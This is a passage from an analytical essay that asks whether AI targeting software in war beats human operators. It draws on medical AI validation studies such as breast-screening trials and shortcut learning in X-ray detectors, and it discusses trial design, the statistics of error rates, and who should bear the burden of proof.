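Secrecy may also hide less from the enemy than from everyone else. Ukrainian investigators read the target list from the computer of a captured Russian drone, but the civilians the drone endangered could not learn its error rate beforehand.

Internal checks are also weak because the people who do them work for the organisation whose weapons they are checking. The test office is independent of the programme managers but not of the defense secretary, who cut its staff with a memo. Even honest officials can find it hard to report that an expensive system doesn't work, and if they soften a secret report, nobody outside can tell.

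Secret test results are a problem when a government cites a weapon's accuracy to persuade the public or other governments, though this doesn't oblige an armed force to publish the results before it uses the weapon. Suppose that 50 of 100 systems outperform people. The armed forces announce success for 45 of those 50, but also for 30 of the other 50, because nobody can check. Only 45 of the 75 announcements, or 60%, are true, so an announcement should raise an outsider's confidence that a system outperforms people only from 50% to 60%. If independent inspection cut the false announcements from 30 to 5, 90% of announcements would be true.

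A similar dispute arose over the war in Iran in May 2026, when Democratic senators asked whether the administration's claims to have crippled Iran's forces matched its classified assessments. Senator Christopher Murphy cited reports that Iran still had up to 70% of its missile and drone capabilities. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, declined to discuss the intelligence agencies' estimates in an open hearing, according to Eastern Mirror's *Pentagon leaders refused to publicly disclose detailed battle damage assessments*. He may well have been right to decline, but the administration had already made its claims publicly, and outsiders could not compare them with the estimates.

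### Checking without publishing everything

Outside evaluators with security clearances could examine the secret evidence and publish only their conclusions, roughly as GAO did with the Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War. For this to work, the force under examination shouldn't choose the evaluators, select their data or decide what they may publish. The last condition is hard to guarantee. Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, an Arabic summary of reporting by the American magazine Responsible Statecraft, reports that the Pentagon recently blocked publication of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter by marking it "controlled unclassified information", a label that restricts the circulation of material that isn't secret. It adds that the Biden administration once tried to use the same label on the test office's reports but gave up after public pressure.

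Evaluators could also keep a set of test images hidden from developers, run the developers' software on them and report only a score. This prevents developers from training on the answers, but repeated scores can leak them. Suppose the test has 1,000 images and two possible labels. A developer who changes the software's answer to one image and resubmits can tell from the score whether the new answer is right, and 1,000 resubmissions would reveal every label. Few developers would cheat so crudely, but ordinary tuning against the same score also leaks information about the labels, only more slowly. Evaluators can reduce the leak by limiting the number of attempts, rounding the scores and replacing the images regularly.

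Outsiders may also suspect that somebody swapped the images in a hidden test after seeing the results. Evaluators could guard against this by publishing a cryptographic hash before the test. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and publishing it would not reveal any images. Years later, an inspector could recompute the hash from the stored file, and if even one pixel had changed, the two strings would almost certainly differ. A match would show that the test was the original one, but not whether it was hard.

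Declassified summaries are easier to arrange. The military's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report (CCAR) for Allegation 1148* (2022), which Airwars holds in its archive, concerns a drone attack on an Islamic State official in al-Qaim, Iraq, in July 2017. Censors removed some classified details, but a reader can still learn that the crew reported the incident themselves and that the weapon landed 300 metres east of its target, on a house. These details show that the weapon missed, rather than that the crew chose the wrong target, which casualty totals can't show. The report nevertheless rejected the allegation of civilian casualties as "not credible", and a reader can't fully assess that judgement from a censored file. A force could also release mostly the summaries that reflect well on it, unless it had to release them all or someone else chose which ones to release.

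A military could release a summary of error rates for versions of its AI targeting software that it no longer uses. Enemies would learn less from these rates than from current ones, although a new version may share some of the old one's weaknesses.

Logs of AI use would address the problem in al-Rawi's case. Each strike record would include which software version contributed, whether it found, ranked or checked the target, what confidence it gave and what the analyst changed. Parts of this already exist. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Maven, puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* cites National Archives advice that agencies should record AI use and its results when they rely on them in decisions. The disclosure would have to stay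 attached as information moved between systems, unlike the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab site.

The log would also have to be accurate. Suppose strikes with AI harm civilians 5% of the time and strikes without it 15%, and there are equal numbers of each. If staff mislabel 30% of each kind, the recorded rates will be 8% and 12%, and the gap will shrink from 10 percentage points to 4. A yes-or-no box would make such mistakes likely, since one analyst might tick it whenever Maven was open on the screen and another only when Maven found the target first. The force could keep the log classified and publish only yearly totals of strikes with and without AI and how many of each it later found to have hit the wrong target.

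## What happened when medical AI said to beat doctors was tested elsewhere?

Medical researchers have compared software with people far more openly than armed forces have. The tasks resemble target recognition, because a network examines an X-ray or photograph and decides whether it shows a disease. Medical papers use other names for the same measures. They call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value", and instead of the false positive rate they give "specificity", which is 100% minus that rate. (In breast screening, "recall" also means asking a woman back for more tests. Here it keeps its statistical sense.)

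### Early claims and the reviews of them

In 2017 researchers reported that a network could classify skin cancer as well as 21 dermatologists, according to *Radiologists versus Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network in *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* matched radiologists at telling normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. It processed 1,344 images in 50 seconds, while the radiologists took 2.3 hours on average. But the test images came from the same institution as the training images. External validation is a harder test because it uses data from places and times not used to build the system.

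Few early studies tested their software elsewhere. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019) reviewed 82 studies and found that only 25 had validated their software externally. Just 14 of those had compared it with clinicians on the same images. In that group, the software's recall was 87.0% and the clinicians' was 86.4%, with false positive rates of 7.5% and 9.5%. The margins of error were several points wide, so the review couldn't show that either was better. It also used the most accurate result from each study, which may have made both look better than they were. Alastair Denniston, who led the review, said in a *Lancet* press release that AI "did not substantially out-perform human diagnosis", according to the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope.

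Breast screening programmes miss between 15% and 35% of cancers, so there seemed to be room for software to help. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021), written for the UK National Screening Committee, reviewed 12 studies of software that reads mammograms (breast X-rays). In five small studies, with 1,086 women in all, every system was more accurate than a single radiologist working in a laboratory. Three larger studies, with 79,910 women, compared 36 systems with decisions that radiologists had made in practice. Of these systems, 34 were less accurate than one radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together.

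Nearly half the women in the small studies had cancer, compared with about 2% in the large ones, and Freeman and colleagues judged the small studies to be at high risk of bias. The large studies were also biased, in a way that may have made the software look worse than it was. The original radiologists had decided which women went for further tests, so a cancer that only the software flagged could go unconfirmed. Suppose the software flagged ten women whom the radiologists had cleared, and four of them had cancer. If only one of these cancers was found during follow-up, the records would show one correct flag and nine false alarms. Investigators of air strikes have the same problem when an analyst rejects a target and nobody ever learns what it was.

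Two of the 36 systems did at least as well as the single radiologist, which matters because a hospital would buy one of the best systems, not an average one. But *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a later review in which software scored higher than radiologists in laboratory studies but about the same as radiologists' past readings of ordinary screening cases.

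### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Many medical studies report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. The AUC is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

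About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so recognising the hospital was a powerful shortcut, like the ground around the vehicles in radar images. A separate network identified each image's hospital correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

The pneumonia network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It therefore did no worse at finding pneumonia in Indiana than within either of its own hospitals. The 0.931 had been too high because it partly reflected the network's ability to tell the hospitals apart.

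Zech and colleagues confirmed this with training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two institutions. When both institutions had the same pneumonia rate, the network did as well in Indiana as on data from those institutions. When one institution's rate was about ten times the other's, the network's score rose on data from those institutions but did not improve in Indiana.

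The score fell significantly in three of the five outside comparisons. The other two used the Indiana images, only 39 of which showed pneumonia, so a moderate fall could have gone undetected.

### COVID-19 and the letter on the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many teams announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Screening COVID-19 Patients Using Digital Images* pooled 16 studies and reported 95% recall and a 4% false positive rate.

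In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, first released in 2020, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way several of these teams had. The positive images came from an online collection and the negative ones from a single American hospital, so a network could use any difference between the two sources to tell them apart. The AUC was 0.992 on held-back images from the same sources but 0.76 on images from other hospitals. The AUC of a second network, trained on images from a single region, fell from 0.995 to 0.70.

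The network used the letter that marks the left or right side of the body on an X-ray as one of its shortcuts, because the letter's style differed between the sources. When DeGrave and colleagues gave one positive image a marker from a negative image, the odds of COVID-19 that the network gave fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 80 to 1. The network would still have called the patient positive, but the letter shouldn't have affected the odds.

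DeGrave and colleagues also considered whether the gap arose instead because "positive" meant different things in the two datasets, since some patients with a positive swab have nothing visible on their X-rays. The gap remained when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. They did find that networks could learn real signs of COVID-19 in the lungs as well as shortcuts.

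External validation can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. If men are more likely than women to test positive at both hospitals, a network that can recognise a patient's sex will score better at both without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore want developers to examine what a network relies on before anyone uses it on patients. Porter and colleagues recommend something similar for weapons.

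Scores on outside data also depend on the quality of the labels, so they can mislead when read alone. The network in *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* did better on outside images than on images from its own dataset, because experts agreed more often about what the outside images showed. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* reports that networks did worse at a second hospital, which used a stricter procedure to diagnose pneumonia.

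Some networks have performed well when tested elsewhere. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* reviews software that looks for tears in the body's main artery. On outside data, the networks apparently had a recall of 93%, compared with 79% for clinicians. Their false positive rate was slightly higher, at 11% against 8%. The comparison is based on four studies and 13 clinicians.

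### Sepsis alerts that few people checked

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone independent had evaluated it. The software warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports the results of an external validation that Wong and colleagues published in 2021. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model had an AUC of 0.63. It flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and 17% of those without it, and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

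By these figures, about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have caught 22 of those cases, missed 44 and raised 159 false alarms. Staff hadn't recognised how poorly the model performed because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. But the hospitals had records of who developed sepsis, so researchers could count the errors afterwards. The results cover only one hospital network and the version of the model it used, and they don't show whether doctors would have caught more cases without the alerts.

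### Two large tests of breast screening

By 2026, a randomised trial in Sweden (MASAI) and a larger study in Germany (PRAIM) had provided the kind of evidence on breast screening that Freeman and colleagues had found missing in 2021.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818 |
| Who decided whether to use AI | Chance | The radiologists, for each examination |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | 6.4 | 6.7 (adjusted) |
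| Cancers found per 1,000, without AI | 5.0 | 5.7 (adjusted) |

In MASAI, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers with 44% less reading work.

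Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help women, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause trouble. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial had decided to call AI no worse if a rise above 20% could be ruled out, so AI narrowly met that standard.

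The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, while recall was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The second difference was statistically significant. Recall here is

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

For the AI group, that is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. But the formula leaves out cancers that nobody has found yet. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 8 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.8 in the other. Luck may explain some of the difference. The rest is presumably cancers still undiagnosed in the comparison group. Finding such cancers early is useful if they would later become dangerous, but leads to unnecessary treatment if they never would. The trial wasn't designed to measure this or deaths from breast cancer.

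Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report the German results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The radiologist first read the mammogram unaided. If the radiologist found nothing suspicious but the software rated the mammogram highly suspicious, it raised an alert and showed where to look. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations the software had tagged as normal.

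PRAIM's main weakness was that radiologists could choose when to use the AI. Some used it for examinations already tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the AI group received too many easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan during the study to give more weight to comparable cases.

The adjustment made a large difference. Without it, the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 6.0 and called back more women for tests (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). With it, the AI group found 6.7 against 5.7 and called back slightly fewer. The adjustment passed a sensible check, showing almost no effect in a comparison where there should have been none. Even so, PRAIM would be much weaker evidence without MASAI, especially as some PRAIM authors work for Vara, which makes the software. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal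 carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread.

Both studies support using AI with radiologists, but neither shows that the software would do better alone. MASAI tested only one version of one product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. The two versions performed about equally on interval cancers.

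### When the software is wrong

The German alerts worked partly because radiologists could look again at the marked area and judge for themselves, but they don't always judge well. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% for very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% for inexperienced ones. The experimenters had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than in normal use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this harms patients.

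Software can also mislead people when it fails to flag something. Ten British screening readers found 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% when they used software that had missed those cancers. The test was small and included an unusually high number of software errors, but the same thing could happen to analysts who rely on Maven.

People may also get worse at working without AI once they use it routinely. At four Polish centres, doctors examining the bowel without AI found growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The study covered only three months before the change and three months after, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. If the effect is real, a study that compares AI with unaided doctors after AI is introduced will measure it against weaker human performance than a study done before.

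### Language models and written cases

Other tests have used language models, which can suggest diagnoses from a description of the patient. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, a now outdated OpenAI model, scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In the 18th Airborne Corps's test, people and software together beat either alone, but in this trial the software did better alone than with doctors. The trial didn't establish why. The doctors may have asked poor questions or rejected correct advice that contradicted their first impression. In another trial, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those given deliberately wrong suggestions in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than the others.

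The person who writes a case has already collected the facts and usually left out most of the irrelevant ones, much as benchmark builders crop a radar image around the vehicle. A doctor with a live patient has to decide what to ask, whom to believe and which tests to order. Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis other than the one that used written cases. He selected the studies alone and didn't aim to find them all, so there may be others. Still, the 92% is not evidence that a language model would outperform doctors in a clinic.

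### What medicine can check and armies can't

Breast screening has several advantages for anyone who wants to measure errors:

| | Breast screening | Attacks in war |
|---|---|---|
| Was a report correct? | A biopsy can usually settle it | Often only the attacker's intelligence says so |
| What did everyone miss? | Many missed cancers appear during follow-up | Missed targets may never be identified |
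| Are outcomes on record? | Missing for 0.1% of women in PRAIM | Missing for many of the people struck |
| Who gets the software? | Chance can decide, as in MASAI | Commanders decide, and may keep no record |
| What follows a false report? | Usually more tests | Possibly a strike |
| Does anyone try to fool it? | No | Yes |

Armies could copy some of these methods, such as registering a study's protocol, as the German team did, or assigning the software to analysts at random. Britain's health service also has a standing programme that measures the people who read mammograms. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) used that programme's data on 1,258 trained readers' assessments of 1,200 examinations, a far better human baseline than any public figure for intelligence analysts.

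Ethics review is harder to copy in a study of machine targeting. An ethics committee approved PRAIM, and the screening sites told women that they were using AI. Researchers cannot ask the people under a drone to consent to a comparison, although a study that uses only recorded video would not put them in new danger.

The biggest obstacle to verifying machine targeting is the lack of anything like a biopsy. A pathologist examines the tissue itself, whereas someone investigating a strike may have only the video and intelligence that led to it. Even a biopsy can confirm only that the software recognised a cancer, not that finding it helped the patient. The MASAI trial has strong evidence on recognition but, after almost five years, only partial evidence on benefit. Similarly, correctly recognising a fighter does not prove that the software reduced civilian harm.

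A score that is good enough for screening may be much too low for an attack. In PRAIM, about 18% of the women called back in the AI group had cancer, so more than four in five call-backs were false alarms. Doctors accept this because the next step is usually another scan.

The evidence from medicine is a reason to distrust a high score on the developers' own data, but not to assume that software will always fail elsewhere. In 2021 Freeman and colleagues were right that the evidence didn't support using AI in breast screening, but a large trial has since supported one way of using it. Maven scored poorly that same year, and later tests could likewise give a different result.

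An army would struggle to run a trial like MASAI, partly because of how long it took. The first women joined in April 2021, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. Breast tumours didn't adapt to the software in that time, but an enemy would have had almost five years to find out what the tested version missed.

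## What test could settle the question, and who bears the burden of proof until then?

An army can't easily run a trial like MASAI in a war, but it could run a staged one on a range. Machines and trained operators would examine the same scenes, and an independent body would set the correct answers in advance. No armed force appears to have published such a trial.

### The same scenes for both

The organisers would place real vehicles and actors across an area and film them with the sensors that the force uses in war. The scenes would include military vehicles, civilian vehicles that resemble them, people carrying guns, people carrying sickles, and objects that neither the software nor the operators had seen before. The independent body would record what every vehicle was and what every actor was doing. Military lawyers would decide which of them an attacker could lawfully strike. If the lawyers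 disagreed about a scene, the organisers could still use it to test recognition.

Some scenes don't show enough to determine the answer, such as the one with the man whose sack might hold food or ammunition. The right response to these scenes is "can't tell", so both sides need that option. The organisers should also count how often each side uses it, because software that always answers "can't tell" never misidentifies anyone but is useless.

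*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with people, recommends giving both the same instructions, answer format and tools. It proposes recruiting a representative sample of adults with a secondary education, but a targeting trial needs trained operators because the claim is about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, calls for details of how much time the people had, what resources they could use and what motivated them. People score lower than they could when these conditions are poor, which would make the machine look better by comparison in a targeting trial. This may have happened when the Air Force gave its DASH-3 crews problems outside their normal training.

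Equal time is harder to define, because software may need only a second. The organisers could take the time limits from real missions and run each scene twice with different operators, once with ten seconds to decide and once with ten minutes. A third group should work with the software, since in most current uses a person approves its output.

A separate team should try to deceive both the software and the human operators, with the same budget for each. The team should have a copy of the software, because an enemy may capture one, and some time to practise against the operators. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly an adversary finds a new way to exploit a system and how quickly its owners can counter it. The trial would therefore need several rounds. After each successful trick, the developers would retrain the software, officers would brief the operators, and the team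 would try again.

The organisers will rarely have the enemy's own equipment. Porter and colleagues point out that American squadrons play the enemy in their own F-22s and F-35s. A human pilot can easily pretend that an F-35 is hostile, but a neural network that ignores it may have either failed or correctly recognised a friendly aircraft. The organisers also need to look beyond their own sense of what is difficult. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, warn that human bias can distort how researchers interpret such comparisons.

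Finally, the errors need weights. In the earlier example, the software missed 10 launchers and wrongly reported 495 other vehicles, while the analyst missed 30 and wrongly reported 99. If a missed launcher counts as 1 and a false report as w, then

software's total = 10 + 495w

analyst's total = 30 + 99w

The totals are equal when w is about 0.05, so the software scores better only if missing a launcher is more than about 20 times as bad as wrongly reporting a vehicle. A commander whose city is under missile attack might think a miss is that much worse. The organisers could publish this break-even ratio and let readers judge, but if they want a single pass mark, they have to choose the weights before anyone sees the results.

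### How many scenes it would take

Suppose the software makes no errors in 300 independent trials. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of that would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The organisers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure, which is to put the upper limit on the risk at about 3/n, where n is the number of cases so far.

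Comparing two error rates takes many more trials. If the rates are a and b, then

trials per side ≈ 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| What the trial has to establish | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| Error rate below 1%, with no errors observed | 300 |
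| Error rate below 1%, with one error observed | About 470 |
| Error rate below 0.1%, with no errors observed | 3,000 |
| That 2% is better than 5% | About 590 per side |
| That 4% is better than 5% | About 6,700 per side |

The third row matters most for civilians. Where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the earlier software needed a false positive rate of about 0.1% for 90% of its reports to be right. To show that it met this rate, testers would have to run it on 3,000 different civilian vehicles without it wrongly reporting any of them.

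Testing the machine and the operators on the same scenes can reduce the number of scenes needed, because only those on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose both are wrong on 3% of scenes, the machine alone on another 1% and the operators alone on another 2%. Their error rates are still 4% and 5%, but about 2,400 shared scenes would be enough to detect the difference. If their errors were unrelated, sharing scenes would barely reduce the number needed.

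### Thirty pictures of one truck

These figures assume that each trial is independent of the others, but 30 pictures of one truck are not 30 independent trials. If the network mistakes that truck for a launcher in one picture, it will probably do so in the next, where the truck has merely turned a little. Statisticians allow for this with

effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of pictures, m is the number per vehicle, and ρ measures how alike the results for one vehicle are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 300 pictures show ten vehicles 30 times each and ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 19 independent trials. A perfect score would then show only that the error rate is below about 14%. With the same clustering, distinguishing 4% from 5% would take more than 100,000 pictures per side, showing about 3,500 vehicles. The large radar dataset from China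 has 40 vehicle models.

Answers from the same person also cluster, and people differ greatly, so 6,700 answers from three analysts would mostly show how those three perform. The trial therefore needs many analysts, but testing more identical copies of the software would add nothing.

Testers often don't know how strongly the results of different tests are related. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) models an assessor with this doubt and finds that a few failures can eventually help establish confidence. If a long run of successes follows an isolated failure, failures probably don't come in clusters, which a record with no failures can't show.

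Testing has to start again after each software update, because a test score applies only to the version tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that results from earlier versions probably can't be reused for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain the models well enough. When Maven was changing every six days in Ukraine, running 300 new trials on each version would have required 50 a day, and distinguishing a 4% rate from a 5% rate would have required more than 1,100 a day. An army could freeze one version, but the enemy would then have longer to learn its weaknesses.

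Developers of driverless cars have a similar problem. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that proving a car's reliability through road tests alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reduced one such requirement from 275 million miles without a death to 69 million by also counting evidence from before the road tests. Armies could do the same if they had good evidence from earlier tests. But car developers know the human standard because governments record road deaths, and armies lack that advantage.

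### Running the software in silence

A staged trial can't reproduce the traffic, weather and clutter of a real war. Hospitals face a similar problem and use silent trials, in which software assesses real patients as they arrive but the doctors never see its output. *The silent trial* describes a trial of software that predicts a kidney obstruction in infants. The software's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found differences in the patients' ages, which kidney was affected and the format of the images. After they corrected for these, the software scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

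The researchers found this out without treating anyone on the basis of a guess. An army could likewise run target-recognition software on live drone video and hide the results from the crew. Porter and colleagues propose logs that would work in a similar way, and compare them to Tesla's testing of its driving software. They warn that the recordings need protection, since an enemy who could read them might work out how the system makes decisions.

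Silent trials also need rules set in advance. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review found huge variation in how researchers run these trials and measure success.

The army would still have to find out what the vehicles actually were. To learn whether the software or the crew made fewer errors, investigators would need to identify only the vehicles on which the two disagreed, which might be 200 out of 10,000. They could keep watching some of these vehicles or send somebody to look. They wouldn't learn how often both were wrong, and they may be unable to identify a vehicle that the crew has destroyed.

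The crew also decides where the camera points. A silent trial can compare how the crew and the software interpret the same video, but it can't show what the software would have found by searching elsewhere.

It also can't measure how people respond to advice they never receive. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment designed to measure that response. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst. Some recommendations were wrong. An army could run a similar experiment with its own operators and recorded video, without endangering anyone.

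The army learns even less about civilian harm from a silent trial. The software might lead commanders to attack more often once they use it, and the enemy won't adapt to a system that hasn't been used in attacks. *AI as an intervention* similarly says that silent trials in medicine measure how a model behaves, and that measuring its effect on patients requires a further study, ideally a randomised one.

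### People haven't passed the test either

Until somebody runs these trials, armed forces have to decide what to use without their results. Trabucco and Heller object that critics demand proof from machines while assuming that soldiers reliably follow the law. They cite an experiment in which people holding a gun became more likely to see guns in other people's hands. Training may not remove such biases. In a study Heller describes, experienced air-defence officers showed the same biases as novices.

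Trabucco and Heller add that if machines turn out to be better, a ban could make war more violent than necessary. They also argue that the law would then require states that have such machines to use them, because attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians when choosing weapons.

Nobody has measured the human error rate in war, so people's accuracy is in doubt as well as the machine's, but that doesn't mean an army should use the machine. Suppose a force makes 1,000 attacks a year and people choose the wrong target in 5% of them. If the machine's true error rate is 4%, each year of delay causes 10 extra wrong attacks. If it is 8%, each year of use causes 30 extra. The force would have to be more than 75% sure that the machine was better before using it reduced the expected number of wrong attacks. With different numbers the threshold could fall below 50%, so the harm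 from delay is a serious argument for using the machine wherever the evidence for it is already good.

Delaying a better machine is also an easier mistake to correct than adopting a worse one. A trial can end the delay, but a force that adopts a worse machine may never find out, because armed forces properly investigate so few of their strikes.

### The same mistake in every copy

Those who want the machine to prove itself first also argue that identical copies of a program share errors. For example, a new type of water tanker might appear in a war zone, and any crew might have a 5% chance of mistaking it for a missile launcher. If 100 crews each see one and judge independently, about five will make the mistake, and very rarely more than ten. If the crews are replaced by 100 identical copies of a program that has a 5% chance of having learned to make this mistake, there is a 95% chance that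 none makes it and a 5% chance that all do.

Both average five mistakes, but the machine's worst case is 100. A force that cares about disasters as well as averages should therefore demand stronger evidence for the machine. Real copies would be less uniform because they would see the tanker from different angles. People also share errors, and a force can correct every copy at once if it notices the first mistake before the other 99 attacks.

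Sparrow and colleagues warn that some machine decisions may be too fast or too remote for people to oversee adequately. More attacks also mean more mistakes at the same error rate. However, commanders choose how many attacks to make, so the worry about scale is as much a reason to limit the pace of attacks as to require greater accuracy.

The third worry is that nobody will answer for a machine's mistake, because responsibility is divided among programmers, commanders and others. Heller replies that this counts against machines only if the accountability gap is larger than the one that already exists for soldiers. The gap for soldiers is large. For example, after the strike that killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her daughter, the military's investigator found that the strike cell had followed its rules. But adding programmers and manufacturers to the people who might be responsible is unlikely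 to narrow the gap.

In her Technology and Society essay, former Navy pilot M.L. Cummings places the burden of proof on industry and the armed forces. She would require an autonomous weapon to be "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances" before anyone uses it against moving or unexpected targets. If a weapon met that standard, she thinks there would be an obligation to use it. She would also remove American arms manufacturers' legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

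Heller endorses her idea of certifying weapons before use, and says lawful use includes checking that the weapon can do the job at least as well as soldiers. The two sides are therefore closer than the argument about a ban suggests, and differ mainly over whether the machine has to be better than people or only as good. This difference matters less in practice than it seems, because even the weaker standard requires a large test. If people and the machine both have a true error rate of 5%, showing that the machine is less than one percentage point worse takes about 5,900 independent trials for each.

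Heller also concedes that the machine's advantages, such as not getting tired, don't show that it already follows the law as well as soldiers do, or guarantee that it ever will. So the poor human record is a good reason to put soldiers through the same trial, but it doesn't excuse the machine from it. It also makes practical sense to put the burden of proof on armed forces and manufacturers, because they have the software, sensors and images to run the trial, whereas critics could almost never prove that a secret system was worse.

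The test would also need a pass mark. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the Pentagon's core rules for buying software are not very specific about how to judge AI when conditions change, although supplementary guidance covers this.

### Incoming missiles and other narrow uses

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that some uses don't have to wait for a general trial of machine targeting. Cummings gives two examples. A person needs about half a second to react to what they see, which can be too long when a rocket is coming in, so defensive systems already fire automatically. A Tomahawk missile can find a fixed, well-mapped building more reliably than a pilot can, using image matching that doesn't rely on machine learning. Testers can try these systems against real rockets and copies of buildings, and they know immediately whether the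 systems worked.

A test of a system on a narrow task applies only where the system's task remains that narrow. A system that protects an isolated base from rockets, with no aircraft nearby, has few harmless objects to mistake for targets. The Patriot systems that shot down two allied jets in 2003 were also defending against missiles, but in a sky full of friendly aircraft. To show with 95% confidence that a system like the Patriot mistakes fewer than one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, testers would need 30,000 independent flights without an error.

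A silent trial could work well for air defence, because flight plans and air traffic control would show what each aircraft was. There is no such record for a pickup truck in a war zone. In peacetime, an air defence battery could track ordinary air traffic with its launchers disconnected and record every aircraft it would have classed as a missile. It could collect thousands of reliably labelled civilian flights this way. But airliners on the same route are not independent trials, and they don't fly like fighters returning from a raid with broken identification equipment, so the battery would also need to practise against military jets.
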